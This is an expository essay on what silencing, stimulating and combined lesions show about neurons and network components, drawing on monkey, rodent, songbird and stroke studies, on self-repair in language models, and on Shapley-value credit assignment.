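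They started with 30 sine waves feeding into a single neuron. If the neuron only adds the waves together, each wave's contribution is identical to the wave. If the neuron doubles the total, each contribution is twice as large but has the same shape. If the neuron passes the total through tanh, which squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1, the contributions no longer have the same shape as the waves.

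Suppose an output depends on two inputs, and the first has the value 1. If the second is 0, adding the first raises the output from 0 to 0.76. If the second is 3, the output is already 0.995, and adding the first raises it by only 0.004. Averaged over the cases with and without the second input, the first input's contribution is 0.76 when the second is 0 and 0.38 when it is 3, even though the first input's own activity is 1 both times.

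Fakhar and colleagues then trained a 36-unit echo state network to continue a chaotic signal. The internal connections of such a network are random and fixed, and training changes only the readout, a weighted sum of the units' activity that produces the output. Unit 32 was almost silent, with activity between −0.0003 and 0.007, but it made a large contribution to the output. Some units' contributions rose and fell with their activity, others' moved in the opposite direction, and others' had no correlation with it. A second network, trained to produce waves of a requested frequency, showed a similar mismatch between activity and contribution.

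Part of the explanation is that the readout multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, so a weak signal with a large weight can have a large effect. The unit with the largest readout weight had a small range of activity but a widely varying contribution, and the unit with the smallest weight had the reverse. Multiplying each unit's activity by its weight gives products that add up to the output. The Shapley values also add up to the output, but they divide it differently because removing a unit changes what the remaining units do. "Contribution" can therefore mean a unit's direct input to the readout, or its total effect, including its influence on other units.

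To keep the network stable, Fakhar and colleagues retrained the readout each time they removed units. Their values therefore reflect what the network loses after this retraining, which may differ from what it loses immediately. The pattern was the same when they repeated the analysis with 50 random starting points.

They also cite evidence from brains. By their account, Schalk and colleagues (2017) showed that some of the information researchers can decode from the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, is causally irrelevant to behaviour. They report that Tremblay and colleagues (2022) found widespread task-related information in regions of the macaque brain that were causally irrelevant to the task. A decoder trained on such regions would work well, but it would use information that the animal's behaviour didn't depend on.

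Each side of the motor cortex mainly drives the opposite arm. *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons* reports that most of the neurons recorded in monkeys responded robustly even when the animal was using the arm on the same side as the neuron, while the opposite arm's muscles were silent or only weakly active. Slight movements of the idle arm couldn't explain this, because only about 5% of neurons responded differently when that arm moved more, as expected by chance. So a neuron in motor cortex can be strongly active during a movement without driving the muscles it is linked to. The recordings can't show whether that activity does something else, such as helping to coordinate the arms.

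### When recordings could be enough

Jones and Kording argue that most systems neuroscientists are really asking about mediation, or whether a stimulus affects behaviour through a particular neuron. Words such as "represents" and "encodes" make it easy to assume that it does, because a code suggests that some other part of the brain decodes it and acts on the result. Some research doesn't need this assumption. For example, an engineer who uses brain activity to control a prosthetic arm needs the activity only to predict the intended movement, not to cause it.

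A unit can also contribute causally without being a mediator. In the three-unit network, only x₁ lies on a path from the stimulus to the output. The stimulus doesn't affect x₂, so x₂ can't mediate the stimulus's effect on the output, but accuracy still depends on x₂. Changing the stimulus from −1 to +1 raises the chance of a +1 output from 0 to 1 when x₂ is intact, but only from 0.37 to 0.63 when x₂ is silenced. Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a moderator because it alters the strength of an effect without transmitting it.

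Jones and Kording accept that recordings could sometimes show whether neurons mediate a stimulus's effect on behaviour. The experimenter controls the stimulus, so its effect on each neuron can be measured. The analysis is straightforward if the experimenter also records every relevant neuron between stimulus and behaviour and there are no unknown causal paths.

Even complete recordings may not show what a neuron contributes. In the three-unit network, the output always equals both x₃ and the sign of x₁ − x₂, so no amount of recording could show which of these the network uses. If x₃ had a little noise of its own, it would sometimes differ from the output, and the recordings would then be evidence for x₁ − x₂. Experimenters can therefore tell the neurons' effects apart only if the neurons vary independently enough or the wiring is known.

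In most brains, experimenters cannot meet the condition of complete recording. In an artificial network, they can record every unit and read every weight, although several units may carry the same information. Brains and recurrent networks such as Fakhar and colleagues' also contain loops, in which a neuron affects others that then affect it. Jones and Kording think neuroscience will need theories that can handle this circular causation, because a simple chain from stimulus through neuron to behaviour does not describe such systems.

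## What does silencing or driving a single neuron show?

Recordings often don't show whether a behaviour uses the signal a neuron carries. Experimenters therefore silence the neuron to test whether the behaviour needs it, or drive it to test whether its activity is enough to produce the behaviour. Either test may have an effect or none, and each of the four results is easy to overinterpret.

| Result | What follows | What doesn't follow |
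|---|---|---|
| Silencing the unit impairs the behaviour | Losing the unit suddenly, in these conditions, changes the behaviour | The unit performs a computation that the behaviour uses |
| Silencing it has no effect | The rest of the system can produce the behaviour without it | The unit contributes nothing when it is intact |
| Driving it produces the behaviour | Extra activity in the unit can trigger the behaviour, given the state of everything else | The unit normally triggers the behaviour |
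| Driving it has no effect | This pattern of activity is not enough by itself | The unit plays no part |

In mammals, researchers usually silence a patch of brain rather than a single cell. A resulting deficit can show that the patch was necessary, but not that any particular cell in it was.

### A decision area that monkeys could do without

*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) compared two areas of the monkey brain. The monkeys watched a patch of motion for about a second and then looked at one of two targets to report its direction. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) responded to the motion. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) seemed closer to the decision because their firing ramped up or down, faster when the motion was stronger, as if they were adding up the evidence.

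Katz and colleagues also calculated each neuron's choice probability, which measures how well its firing predicts the choice when the stimulus stays the same. A value of 0.5 means the firing is unrelated to the choice, and 1 means it predicts the choice perfectly. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so anyone with only the recordings would have looked for the decision in LIP.

The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences cell bodies but not the fibres that pass between them. The monkeys' sensitivity to motion fell by 68.5% across six sessions with part of MT silenced, but by only 3.7% across 21 sessions with part of LIP silenced, which was not statistically significant. Their test statistic implies a margin of error of roughly 5.5 percentage points, so silencing LIP may have had a small effect, but not one comparable to that of silencing MT.

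Electrodes next to the injection site confirmed that the drug had silenced the neurons, so a failed injection does not explain the null result. In a separate task, where the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, silencing LIP made them choose targets on the side of space opposite the injection 8.9% less often. The injections therefore affected behaviour, but not the judgement of motion that LIP's activity had tracked so well.

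Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues challenged this conclusion in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022). They mapped where LIP's decision-related neurons were in each of four monkeys, then silenced a volume about 1.5 times as large as in the earlier work. In the first 100 trials after silencing, which they analysed separately, all four monkeys chose the side opposite the silenced area less often. In sessions with a clear initial bias, the monkeys were right about 60% of the time when that side was correct, compared with 80% to 100% for the other side.

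In most sessions the bias had almost disappeared by 500 trials, although the neurons were still silent. It also weakened from one session to the next in the three monkeys that received muscimol. An average over long sessions in experienced animals could therefore miss the bias. At the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys still strongly preferred treats on the unaffected side, so they seem to have compensated only in the task they had practised.

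Katz and colleagues had looked for compensation within and across sessions and found no sign of it. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections missed many of the relevant neurons and that the spared ones took over quickly. They also think the earlier stimulus may have been so easy to see that the monkeys did not need to add up evidence over time.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither found a consistent loss of sensitivity to the evidence, and the effect in the later study was mainly a bias towards one side. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that a bias is to be expected when the other hemisphere's LIP still represents the evidence for both choices. This is plausible, but neglecting one side of space could also cause a bias, so the bias is weak evidence that LIP adds up the evidence about motion. Their more general conclusion, that a cause need not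 be necessary, is better supported.

### What an unchanged behaviour can hide

Redundancy is the most familiar reason why silencing a neuron may cause no deficit. In monkeys, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus both control eye movements, and each has its own connections to the motor circuits of the brainstem. *Methods matter* recounts that permanently destroying either structure causes only a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one. An experimenter who destroyed just one structure in each animal, and tested the animal after it recovered, would conclude that it needs neither.

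Compensation can also appear in brain activity. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* (Klink, Aubry and colleagues, 2021) describes two monkeys with damage to part of the left prefrontal cortex. The correlations between activity in different frontal regions were disrupted at first but had nearly returned to normal eight weeks later. After matching damage on the right, the correlations did not recover.

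A task can also be too easy to reveal a deficit. Suppose an animal's accuracy at judging motion is

accuracy = Φ(k × s)

where s is the strength of the motion, k is the animal's sensitivity, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0.5 towards 1 as its input grows from zero. Suppose too that silencing an area halves k from 2 to 1. With strong motion (s = 3), accuracy falls from almost exactly 100% to 99.9%, and nobody would notice. With weak motion (s = 0.5), it falls from 84% to 69%. Katz and colleagues varied the strength of the motion and compared whole curves of this kind, which is one reason to take their small LIP effect seriously.

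If a behaviour is unchanged after a lesion, the surviving circuit is enough to support it. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* (Seghier and Price, 2023) quotes the biologist Paul Grobstein's view that a lesion can prove the surviving circuit "adequate to support a behavior but not that it is necessary". For example, if a monkey still judges motion normally without part of its LIP, the rest of its brain is adequate for the task.

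Seghier and Price think Grobstein goes too far, because a region may be necessary if the same damage causes the same lasting symptom in everyone. But they ask whether "necessary" is the right word for a region whose loss matters only until the surviving circuits adapt. They prefer to call a region "critical" if damage to it affects processing and might cause symptoms at some point.

### Deficits that come from somewhere else

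A deficit can also be misleading. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) compared sudden silencing with permanent damage in the same brain areas. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Earlier work had shown that rats could still do this after losing motor cortex, when first tested five to ten days later. But when Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, performance dropped sharply and their paw movements became disordered. The team later destroyed the motor cortex of one of the five, and ten days afterwards that rat performed the skill as before.

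Stimulating motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, even though the light was too weak to make a resting rat move. Neither disturbance shows where the rat stores the skill. Motor cortex sends signals to several deeper structures, and a sudden change in those signals can stop the structures from doing work they could otherwise do on their own.

Otchy and colleagues traced such an effect in zebra finches, whose song circuit is well mapped. An area called Nif excites another area, HVC, which is thought to generate the song's timing. In five birds with Nif destroyed on both sides, the song sounded normal when singing resumed two days later. In five others, muscimol in Nif degraded the song within about 20 minutes, until it resembled the babbling of a young bird. The same dose 0.3 to 0.5 millimetres above Nif had no effect, so the drug leaking into HVC does not explain the degraded song.

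To see what happened in the hours between, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC, and analysed the four birds in which the damage was nearly complete. HVC's background activity collapsed immediately. It then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours, so about 5% of the loss would remain after ten hours. The song was reliably back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during singing was back to normal by the third.

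The researchers think the most likely explanation is that neurons adjust themselves to keep their activity near its usual level. For example, an HVC neuron might fire when its input reaches 12. It receives 10 from the previous neuron in a chain and 3 from Nif, so it fires. Without Nif it receives only 10, and the chain stops. If the neuron responds to its own silence by gradually lowering its threshold to 9, the chain runs again without the bird having to relearn any of the song. A simulated chain with this kind of adjustment went through the same stages as the birds, slowing down and often stopping early before it recovered. The researchers note that other mechanisms could have produced the recovery.

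Otchy and colleagues propose calling a circuit "permissive" if a behaviour depends on its activity from moment to moment but gets no essential information from it, and "instructive" if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour can't get elsewhere. Nif seems to be permissive for singing a song the bird already knows. It could still be instructive for learning songs, and they cite evidence that young birds need its input to HVC to learn by imitation.

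The distant effects can reach the opposite hemisphere. In *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex*, silencing the left motor cortex changed the firing of premotor neurons on both sides. Some neurons stopped firing during movements, while others that had been nearly silent began to fire large bursts.

The large MT effect in Katz and colleagues' study also came from sudden silencing. Performance recovered when they moved the stimulus to a part of the visual field that the drug had not affected, which rules out general drowsiness or distraction. The recovery doesn't fully rule out Otchy and colleagues' worry, because silencing MT could disturb a later area at the matching place in its own map of the visual field. Many kinds of evidence support MT's role in perceiving motion, and this experiment would be less convincing without the others.

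### Driving one cortical neuron, or fourteen

Experiments that drive neurons suggest a larger role for single cells. In *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, Houweling and Brecht (2008) trained rats to lick when they noticed electrical stimulation of the barrel cortex, which handles touch from the whiskers. They then used a fine electrode to make a single neuron there fire about 14 spikes, which induced a response in 5% of trials on average. The effect varied greatly from cell to cell. It was weak for cells that appeared to be excitatory, and stronger but more variable for those that appeared to be inhibitory.

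Five per cent is a small effect, but it comes from one of the millions of cells in a rat's cortex. Later experiments by overlapping teams support the finding. In *Spiking Irregularity and Frequency Modulate the Behavioral Report of Single-Neuron Stimulation* (2014), Doron, von Heimendahl and colleagues again found larger effects from fast-spiking cells, which are probably inhibitory, and for these cells the effect depended on how irregular the spikes were. In *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance* (2018), Borst and Houweling found that strong activity in one neuron could help an animal detect a real touch if that neuron responded strongly to the whiskers.

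In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) used light to activate chosen sets of excitatory neurons in the upper layers of mouse barrel cortex. Trained mice licked for a reward when they detected the stimulation. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each session's data and read off how many active neurons corresponded to different points on the curve.

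| Point on the curve | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| 10% of the way up | 14 |
| Halfway | 22 |
| 90% of the way up | 37 |

At the halfway point of the fitted curve, each extra neuron raised the probability of a lick by about 0.05. Dalgleish and colleagues call 14 neurons the perceptual threshold, though the 10% criterion they used is a convention. On the fitted curve, a single neuron would have almost no effect, and Dalgleish and colleagues suggest several reasons why this differs from Houweling and Brecht's result. The single-cell experiments mostly stimulated neurons in a deeper layer that sends output from the cortex, their strongest effects came from inhibitory cells, and the animals and training were different.

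Driving neurons has side effects, just as silencing them does. As Dalgleish and colleagues activated more neurons, activity fell in more of the surrounding ones. To find out which change the mice were responding to, the researchers compared how well each one predicted licking on data not used for the fit. The number of activated target neurons explained 66% of the variation. Suppression of their neighbours explained about 1%, and activation of neighbours did not help predict licking. The target neurons are therefore the most likely cause, at least within the small region that the microscope covered.

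A trained animal may notice that something odd is happening in its brain without feeling a touch on its whiskers. In *Optoception*, mice learned to use stimulation of several brain regions as a cue for which way to go, and in some cases could detect a single pulse of laser light. When Dalgleish and colleagues tested 19 mice on small groups of neurons, the average detection rate rose from 17% of trials in one session to 28% in the next, with no clear difference between stimulating the same neurons and stimulating new ones. The mice appear to have learned to detect extra activity in the area generally. These experiments are good evidence that a brain can use a few extra spikes, but they don't show that the animal normally relies on any particular neuron to feel a touch.

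Driving and silencing LIP gave different results. Jeurissen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which electrically stimulating LIP neurons that represented one target made monkeys slightly more likely to choose it. Katz and colleagues object that an electric current can also excite connected areas, including by travelling backwards along incoming fibres. If so, the stimulation may have worked through another part of the brain.

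### Self-repair in language models

In an artificial network, an experimenter can remove exactly one component and be sure it is gone. Even so, the damage is often smaller than the component's contribution, because later components compensate for the loss.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang and colleagues, is a well-known early example of a network compensating for removed components. They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, copied "Mary" into the answer. When the researchers removed all three, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only about 5%. Other heads, which had been contributing little, now copied the name instead. The researchers called these backup heads.

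In a made-up example, head A adds 3 points to the score for "Mary", and a later head, B, adds 0.5. When the experimenter removes A, the running total that B takes as input no longer contains a strong signal for "Mary", and B's trained weights make it add 2.5 points instead. A's direct contribution is 3 points, but the total effect of removing it is a drop of only 1, because self-repair makes up two thirds of the loss.

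In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same thing in whole layers of a seven-billion-parameter model. Removing one attention layer caused a later one to contribute more. Some late layers normally lowered the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when the answer had less support. Dropout cannot explain this robustness, because the model was trained without it. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any of them.

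Removing a component can lower the output by less than the component contributed, even without a backup, because a later component may suppress the output less. Suppose a later component always subtracts half of whatever score "Mary" has already received, so a score of 4 becomes 2. If the experimenter removes a head that supplied 2 of the 4, the remaining 2 becomes 1. The head contributed 2 points, but removing it lowers the final score by only 1. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, identified a head in GPT-2 small that does something like this, and attributed part of the model's self-repair to that head.

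Some self-repair occurs because a language model rescales its running total according to its overall size before producing an answer. In a simplified version, suppose the total is the pair of numbers (6, 8), whose length is 10, and the score for "Mary" is the first number divided by the length, or 0.6. Removing a head that contributed (2, 0) leaves (4, 8). If the first number were still divided by 10, the score would fall to 0.4. But the length is now only 8.9, so the score is 0.45. Rescaling has recovered about a quarter of the loss without any component taking over the head's job. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that this rescaling could repair up to 30% of a head's direct effect. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overcompensated.

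These measurements come from models much smaller than today's leading ones, so the percentages may not carry over, but the problem of interpretation does. When Gao and colleagues amplified their hallucination neurons in newer models, the later layers were free to respond, so the measured changes in behaviour included any compensation by those layers. An experimenter can measure a component's direct effect by removing it while holding the later components at the values they had before the removal. An ordinary removal gives the total effect, which includes the later components' responses.

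Self-repair in a language model also differs from recovery in a brain. Otchy and colleagues' finches took hours to recover and Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys took hundreds of trials, during which something in the brain changed. A language model's weights do not change during the test. Its later components compensate within a single run because they respond in their ordinary way to an unusual input, so testing the model sooner would not avoid the effect.

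### What to put in a removed part's place

Removing a component from a network means replacing its activity with some other value, and the effect depends on the value chosen. Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 when a sentence mentions a city and 4 when it doesn't. The next stage subtracts 5 and answers "city" if the result is positive. Here is how different replacement values change the answer for a sentence that mentions a city.

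| Replacement | Neuron's activity | Result at the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 |
| Average over all sentences | 5 | 0 |
| Value from another sentence about a city | 6 | +1 |
| Value from a sentence without a city | 4 | −1 |

Setting the neuron to zero makes the next stage's output wrong and five times as certain as it ever normally is. That damage comes mostly from losing the constant part of the activity, which carries no information about cities. Setting the neuron to its average, 5, keeps the constant part and removes only the information, so the next stage's output is undecided, but no real sentence produces an activity of 5. Using the neuron's value from another sentence is more realistic, but the result depends on which sentence the experimenter picks. The experimenter therefore has to try many sentences or choose a closely matched pair, like the sentences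 about the Colosseum and the Louvre.

A component can therefore be necessary under one method and irrelevant under another without either result being wrong. The imaginary animal's tonic unit, which was always active, is the extreme case. Setting its activity to zero abolishes turning, but setting it to its average changes nothing because it was already at that level.

In Otchy and colleagues' terms, the tonic unit is permissive. Muscimol acts roughly like setting a unit to zero, removing both a neuron's steady background drive and any information it carries. If experimenters could hold Nif at its average output, HVC might keep working and the song might survive, though this is a guess, because Nif's output normally varies over time. No drug can do this, but researchers can hold a unit in an artificial network at its average. If the result differs greatly from setting the unit to zero, the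 unit's main role may be to keep the others in their working range.

### A single weight that wrecks a model

Self-repair has limits. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues reported that zeroing one particular weight among the roughly seven billion in an early Llama model left the model unable to produce sensible text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, grew about a thousandfold, and its accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell to chance. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did far less harm.

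By the test of necessity, this weight is about as important as a part can be, but the damage doesn't show what the weight does, because the model lost everything at once. A researcher who tested only arithmetic could have concluded that it was an arithmetic weight, and one who tested only translation that it was a translation weight. The same problem arises with the chip's transistors whose lesions stopped all three games.

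Yu and colleagues also traced the effects of removing the weight. The weight, in an early layer, helps to produce one enormous activation that persists through the later layers. With the weight set to zero, the model became much more likely to produce common words such as "the". When they restored the activation by hand but left the weight at zero, the model regained about 42% of its lost accuracy, so the weight acts partly through this activation and partly in some other way. These experiments partly explain how the damage spreads, which the collapse alone could not, but they don't show that the model keeps its knowledge of language in that weight.

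### When one unit is worth testing

Some single cells do control a behaviour, and they have been easiest to find in small nervous systems. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers can identify the same neuron from one animal to the next. One of them, called RIS, becomes active when the worm sleeps. Turek, Lewandrowski and Bringmann (2013) found that worms without RIS lacked normal sleep-like rest, and that activating it with light made awake worms stop moving. Silencing and driving RIS support the same conclusion, and the behaviour is simple enough for both results to be clear.

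In *The command neuron concept*, Kupfermann and Weiss (1978) proposed that a "command neuron" must be both necessary and sufficient to start a behaviour. Few cells meet this standard. A fish has two giant neurons called Mauthner cells, one on each side of the hindbrain. A single spike in one of them is sufficient to start an escape, making the fish bend sharply away from a threat. But the cells aren't necessary for escape. Fish that have lost them can still escape, usually after a slightly longer delay, because other neurons can start a similar movement.

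In larger brains, the best candidates for such experiments are neurons at points where many signals pass through a few cells. *What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour* compares cells at two stages of whisker control in rats. In the facial nucleus, which contains the neurons that drive the whisker muscles, each spike in one cell causes a brief twitch, usually of a single whisker and always after about the same delay. In motor cortex, the effect of a spike unfolds over a longer time and depends on the other spikes around it. The facial neuron's effect is easier to interpret because the neuron acts so directly on the muscle, but for the same reason it reveals little about why the rat moves its whiskers.

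The wiring can help an experimenter tell whether a unit is at such a bottleneck, by showing whether there are other routes from input to output. In an artificial network, one can also compare the direct effect of removing the unit with the total effect. If they are nearly equal, later components are not compensating on that input. In an animal, the nearest equivalent is to measure behaviour from the first trials onwards and again after days of recovery, since a deficit that appears immediately and never fades is harder to attribute to a temporary disturbance elsewhere.

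The experiment also has to measure a narrow behaviour and use other behaviours as controls. Zhou and colleagues, for example, could see what their waterfall unit contributed when they measured accuracy on each kind of place separately. A unit that passes all these checks probably makes a specific contribution, but one that fails them may still matter if it contributes jointly with other units in a way that testing one unit at a time cannot detect.

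## Does disturbing many units in combination give the right answer?

Removing neurons one at a time misses any pair in which each neuron can take over the other's function. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* describes a similar case with whole brain structures in monkeys. The animals could still detect spots of light after the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, was destroyed. Destroying part of the primary visual cortex stopped them from detecting the spots, but they recovered this ability within a month or two. After damage to both structures, they were completely blind in the part of the visual field that both lesions affected.

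Two units are easy to test in every combination, but ten units have 1,024 combinations and thirty have more than a billion. An experimenter who could test them all would still have to interpret the results. Shapley values condense the results into one number for each unit.

### Sharing out the credit

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. To apply it to a network, let v(S) be the network's score when only the units in the set S are intact. Start with every unit removed, and restore them one at a time in some order. A unit's marginal contribution is the change in the score when it returns, and its Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders:

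φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(Sᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ)]

Here n is the number of units, the sum runs over all n! orders, and Sᵢ is the set of units that return before unit i.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) lists four axioms that no other way of sharing the credit satisfies together.

- The values of all the units add up to the score of the intact system (or, if the system still scores something with every unit removed, to the difference between the two scores).
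- Two units that make the same difference to every combination have the same value.
- A unit that never makes a difference has a value of zero.
- If a score is the sum of two other scores, a unit's value for the total is the sum of its values for the two parts.

These rules are sensible for dividing money, but whether they are right for describing a network depends on what one wants to know. The small circuits below show some of what the rules leave out.

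An exact calculation requires scoring all 2ᴺ combinations of N units, which is about half a million combinations for 19 units and about 10⁷⁷ for 256. Researchers therefore sample at random from the orders in which units can be added, and average the resulting changes in score. The estimate is unbiased, and its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders sampled. If a unit's marginal contribution is 0 in half of the orders and 1 in the other half, sampling 1,000 orders gives a typical error of about 0.016.

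### Three small circuits

Suppose a circuit has two units, A and B, and scores 1 if it produces its output and 0 if it doesn't. Both units are removed, then returned one at a time. If either unit is enough to produce the output, the first to return raises the score to 1 and the second adds nothing. If the circuit needs both, the first adds nothing and the second raises the score to 1. Each unit comes first in half of the orders, so each unit's value, which is its average contribution, is 1/2 in both cases.

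Suppose a circuit has three units: a driver that produces the output, a rival that blocks the output, and a brake that blocks the rival. Removing the brake lets the rival block the output. Removing the rival as well restores the output.

| Circuit | Unit | Score without this unit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | A | 1 | 1/2 |
| | B | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both needed | A | 0 | 1/2 |
| | B | 0 | 1/2 |
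| Driver, rival and brake | Driver | 0 | 5/6 |
| | Rival | 1 | −1/6 |
| | Brake | 0 | 1/3 |

In the three-unit circuit, the rival lowers the score only if it returns after the driver and before the brake, which happens in one of the six orders. The brake raises the score only if it returns last, which happens in two. The driver raises it in every order except rival, driver, brake. Removing units one at a time would suggest that the driver and the brake are equally important and that the rival does nothing. The Shapley values show that the driver matters more than the brake and that the rival lowers the score on average.

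But the Shapley values don't distinguish the two-unit circuits, which single removals distinguish perfectly. To tell them apart from combined removals, one can calculate how far the joint effect of two units differs from the sum of their separate effects:

I = v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅)

This interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either unit suffices, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 when the circuit needs both. In a larger system, researchers average the same quantity over different combinations of the other units. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) applies this measure to blocks of information that a robot's control model receives at different times. It treats a positive result as consistent with complementarity and a negative one as consistent with redundancy or suppression.

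The sign of an interaction still needs interpreting. In the three-unit circuit, the interaction between the brake and the rival averages +1/2 because the rival does less harm when the brake is present, although the two don't cooperate in any ordinary sense.

### The Sprague effect

In a brain, too, a second lesion can partly reverse the effects of the first. In 1966, James Sprague reported that cats with a large lesion in the visual cortex on one side seemed blind to the opposite side of space. *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect* recounts that they partly recovered when he also removed the superior colliculus on the undamaged side. He hypothesised that this colliculus had been inhibiting the one on the damaged side. On this account, the colliculus on the damaged side is the driver, the opposite colliculus is the rival, and the visual cortex had acted as the brake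 by counterbalancing the inhibition.

Later work supports Sprague's idea of inhibition, but not his claim that it comes from the opposite colliculus. According to *Seeing without a Scene*, injecting that colliculus with ibotenic acid, which inactivates neurons but spares the fibres passing between them, does not produce the Sprague effect. The inhibition seems to come from fibres that start in the substantia nigra and pass through one colliculus on their way to the other. Surgery cuts these fibres along with the colliculus. The interaction Sprague found between the two lesions was real, but a Shapley analysis of the same surgery would also have assigned the negative value to the colliculus rather than to the fibres.

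How widely the effect applies is also uncertain. *Cortical Visual Impairment in Childhood* describes an adult with a midbrain tumour whose neglect of the left side of space disappeared after damage to the colliculus on the side opposite the original lesion. This is one patient, who might have recovered anyway.

Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026), in *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, looked for something similar in two monkeys. When they silenced the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex, 115 neurons in the colliculus on that side responded 98% less to images. Silencing the opposite colliculus as well did not restore the responses. However, if the silencing spared the fibres from the substantia nigra, those fibres could still have been inhibiting the neurons.

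This result also complicates the example of the two redundant structures. If the colliculus depends so heavily on signals from the cortex, it can't simply take over when the cortex is lost. The monkeys in the older experiments did need weeks to recover. The score for a combination of lesions in a brain therefore depends on how long ago the lesions happened, and probably on their order.

### A network that plays Space Invaders

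The weights of an artificial network can stay fixed throughout an experiment, so the same combination of lesions always leaves the same network. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and combined lesions in a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections, which was small enough to examine completely. A separate network compressed each frame of Space Invaders into six numbers, and the small network used the numbers from two frames to choose one of six actions. An evolutionary algorithm had produced the small network by adding, removing and adjusting neurons and connections over many generations, keeping the versions that scored best.

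The network played poorly, averaging 337 points, compared with 148 for random actions and 1,652 for a human. But it had learned something, because its score fell to 175 when the researchers replaced the game with noise and to 129 when they shuffled its connection weights.

Fakhar and Hilgetag first removed each neuron and connection one at a time. They then sampled 1,000 orders for each part, which gave about 70,000 different combinations of lesions. The inputs have negative numbers, so neuron −4 is an input, and neuron 0 is one of the six outputs.

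| Part | Effect of removing it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 0, with all 11 of its connections | Little | Highest of any neuron |
| Connection from neuron 0 to itself | Largest loss of any part | Highest of any connection |
| Connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0 | Little | Strongly negative |

The single-removal results look contradictory, because removing the connection from neuron 0 to itself was disastrous, but removing the whole neuron, including that connection, did almost no harm.

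Neuron 0 stands for "no action". Neuron −4 excites it, and an inhibitory connection to itself keeps it quiet. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 becomes so active that it outcompetes the other outputs, and the player freezes and gets shot. Removing the input from neuron −4 as well restores the score, because nothing then drives neuron 0 hard enough to win. The self-connection is therefore a brake, and the input from neuron −4 is a rival. The driver is an input that excites neuron 4, which stands for one of the actions the intact network chose most often. The evolved solution is awkward because it adds a brake when the harmful connection could have been deleted.

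This explains the ranking of the connections very well, but it explains less well why neuron 0 ranks first among the neurons, which Fakhar and Hilgetag also attribute to the self-connection. Removing neuron 0 removes both the brake and the rival's route to the output, so the two losses should cancel, as they did when it was the only neuron removed. Its high value must come from combinations in which other neurons are missing too, and the analysis of the self-connection doesn't explain those cases.

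The researchers also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between neurons' activity. Lesions that changed the correlations more also lowered the score more. This agreement would normally reassure an experimenter that the single lesions had found the right parts, but the Shapley values had no such relationship with the correlations. Two sources of evidence can therefore agree because both come from the same lesions.

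Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give "biased" results, but that may be too strong for some purposes. A single lesion correctly shows that almost nothing would happen if neuron 0 failed. It is misleading only when taken as a measure of everything neuron 0 does.

### Combined lesions in stroke patients

Strokes damage many regions at once and differently in each patient, so they provide some of the thousands of combined lesions that nobody could make deliberately in a human brain. Researchers can train a program on the patients' lesions and symptoms, use it to predict the score for combinations that no patient has, and calculate Shapley values from the predictions. The units are then whole regions or bundles of fibres. In *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, which used data from 272 patients, some of the largest contributions to movement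 came from the internal capsule and the corticospinal tract. This is the expected result, because both carry commands from the cortex towards the muscles.

For a stricter test, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, took the real lesions of 581 patients and invented the symptoms. In some simulations, a patient's score depended on one of 41 brain areas, and in others on two areas that interacted. If x and y are the intact proportions of two areas, the score for mutual inhibition was

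2xy / (x² + y²)

This is 1 when the two areas are equally intact and 0 when only one is completely destroyed. If only the second area is half destroyed, the value is 0.8. Destroying half of the first area as well brings it back to 1, as in the Sprague effect.

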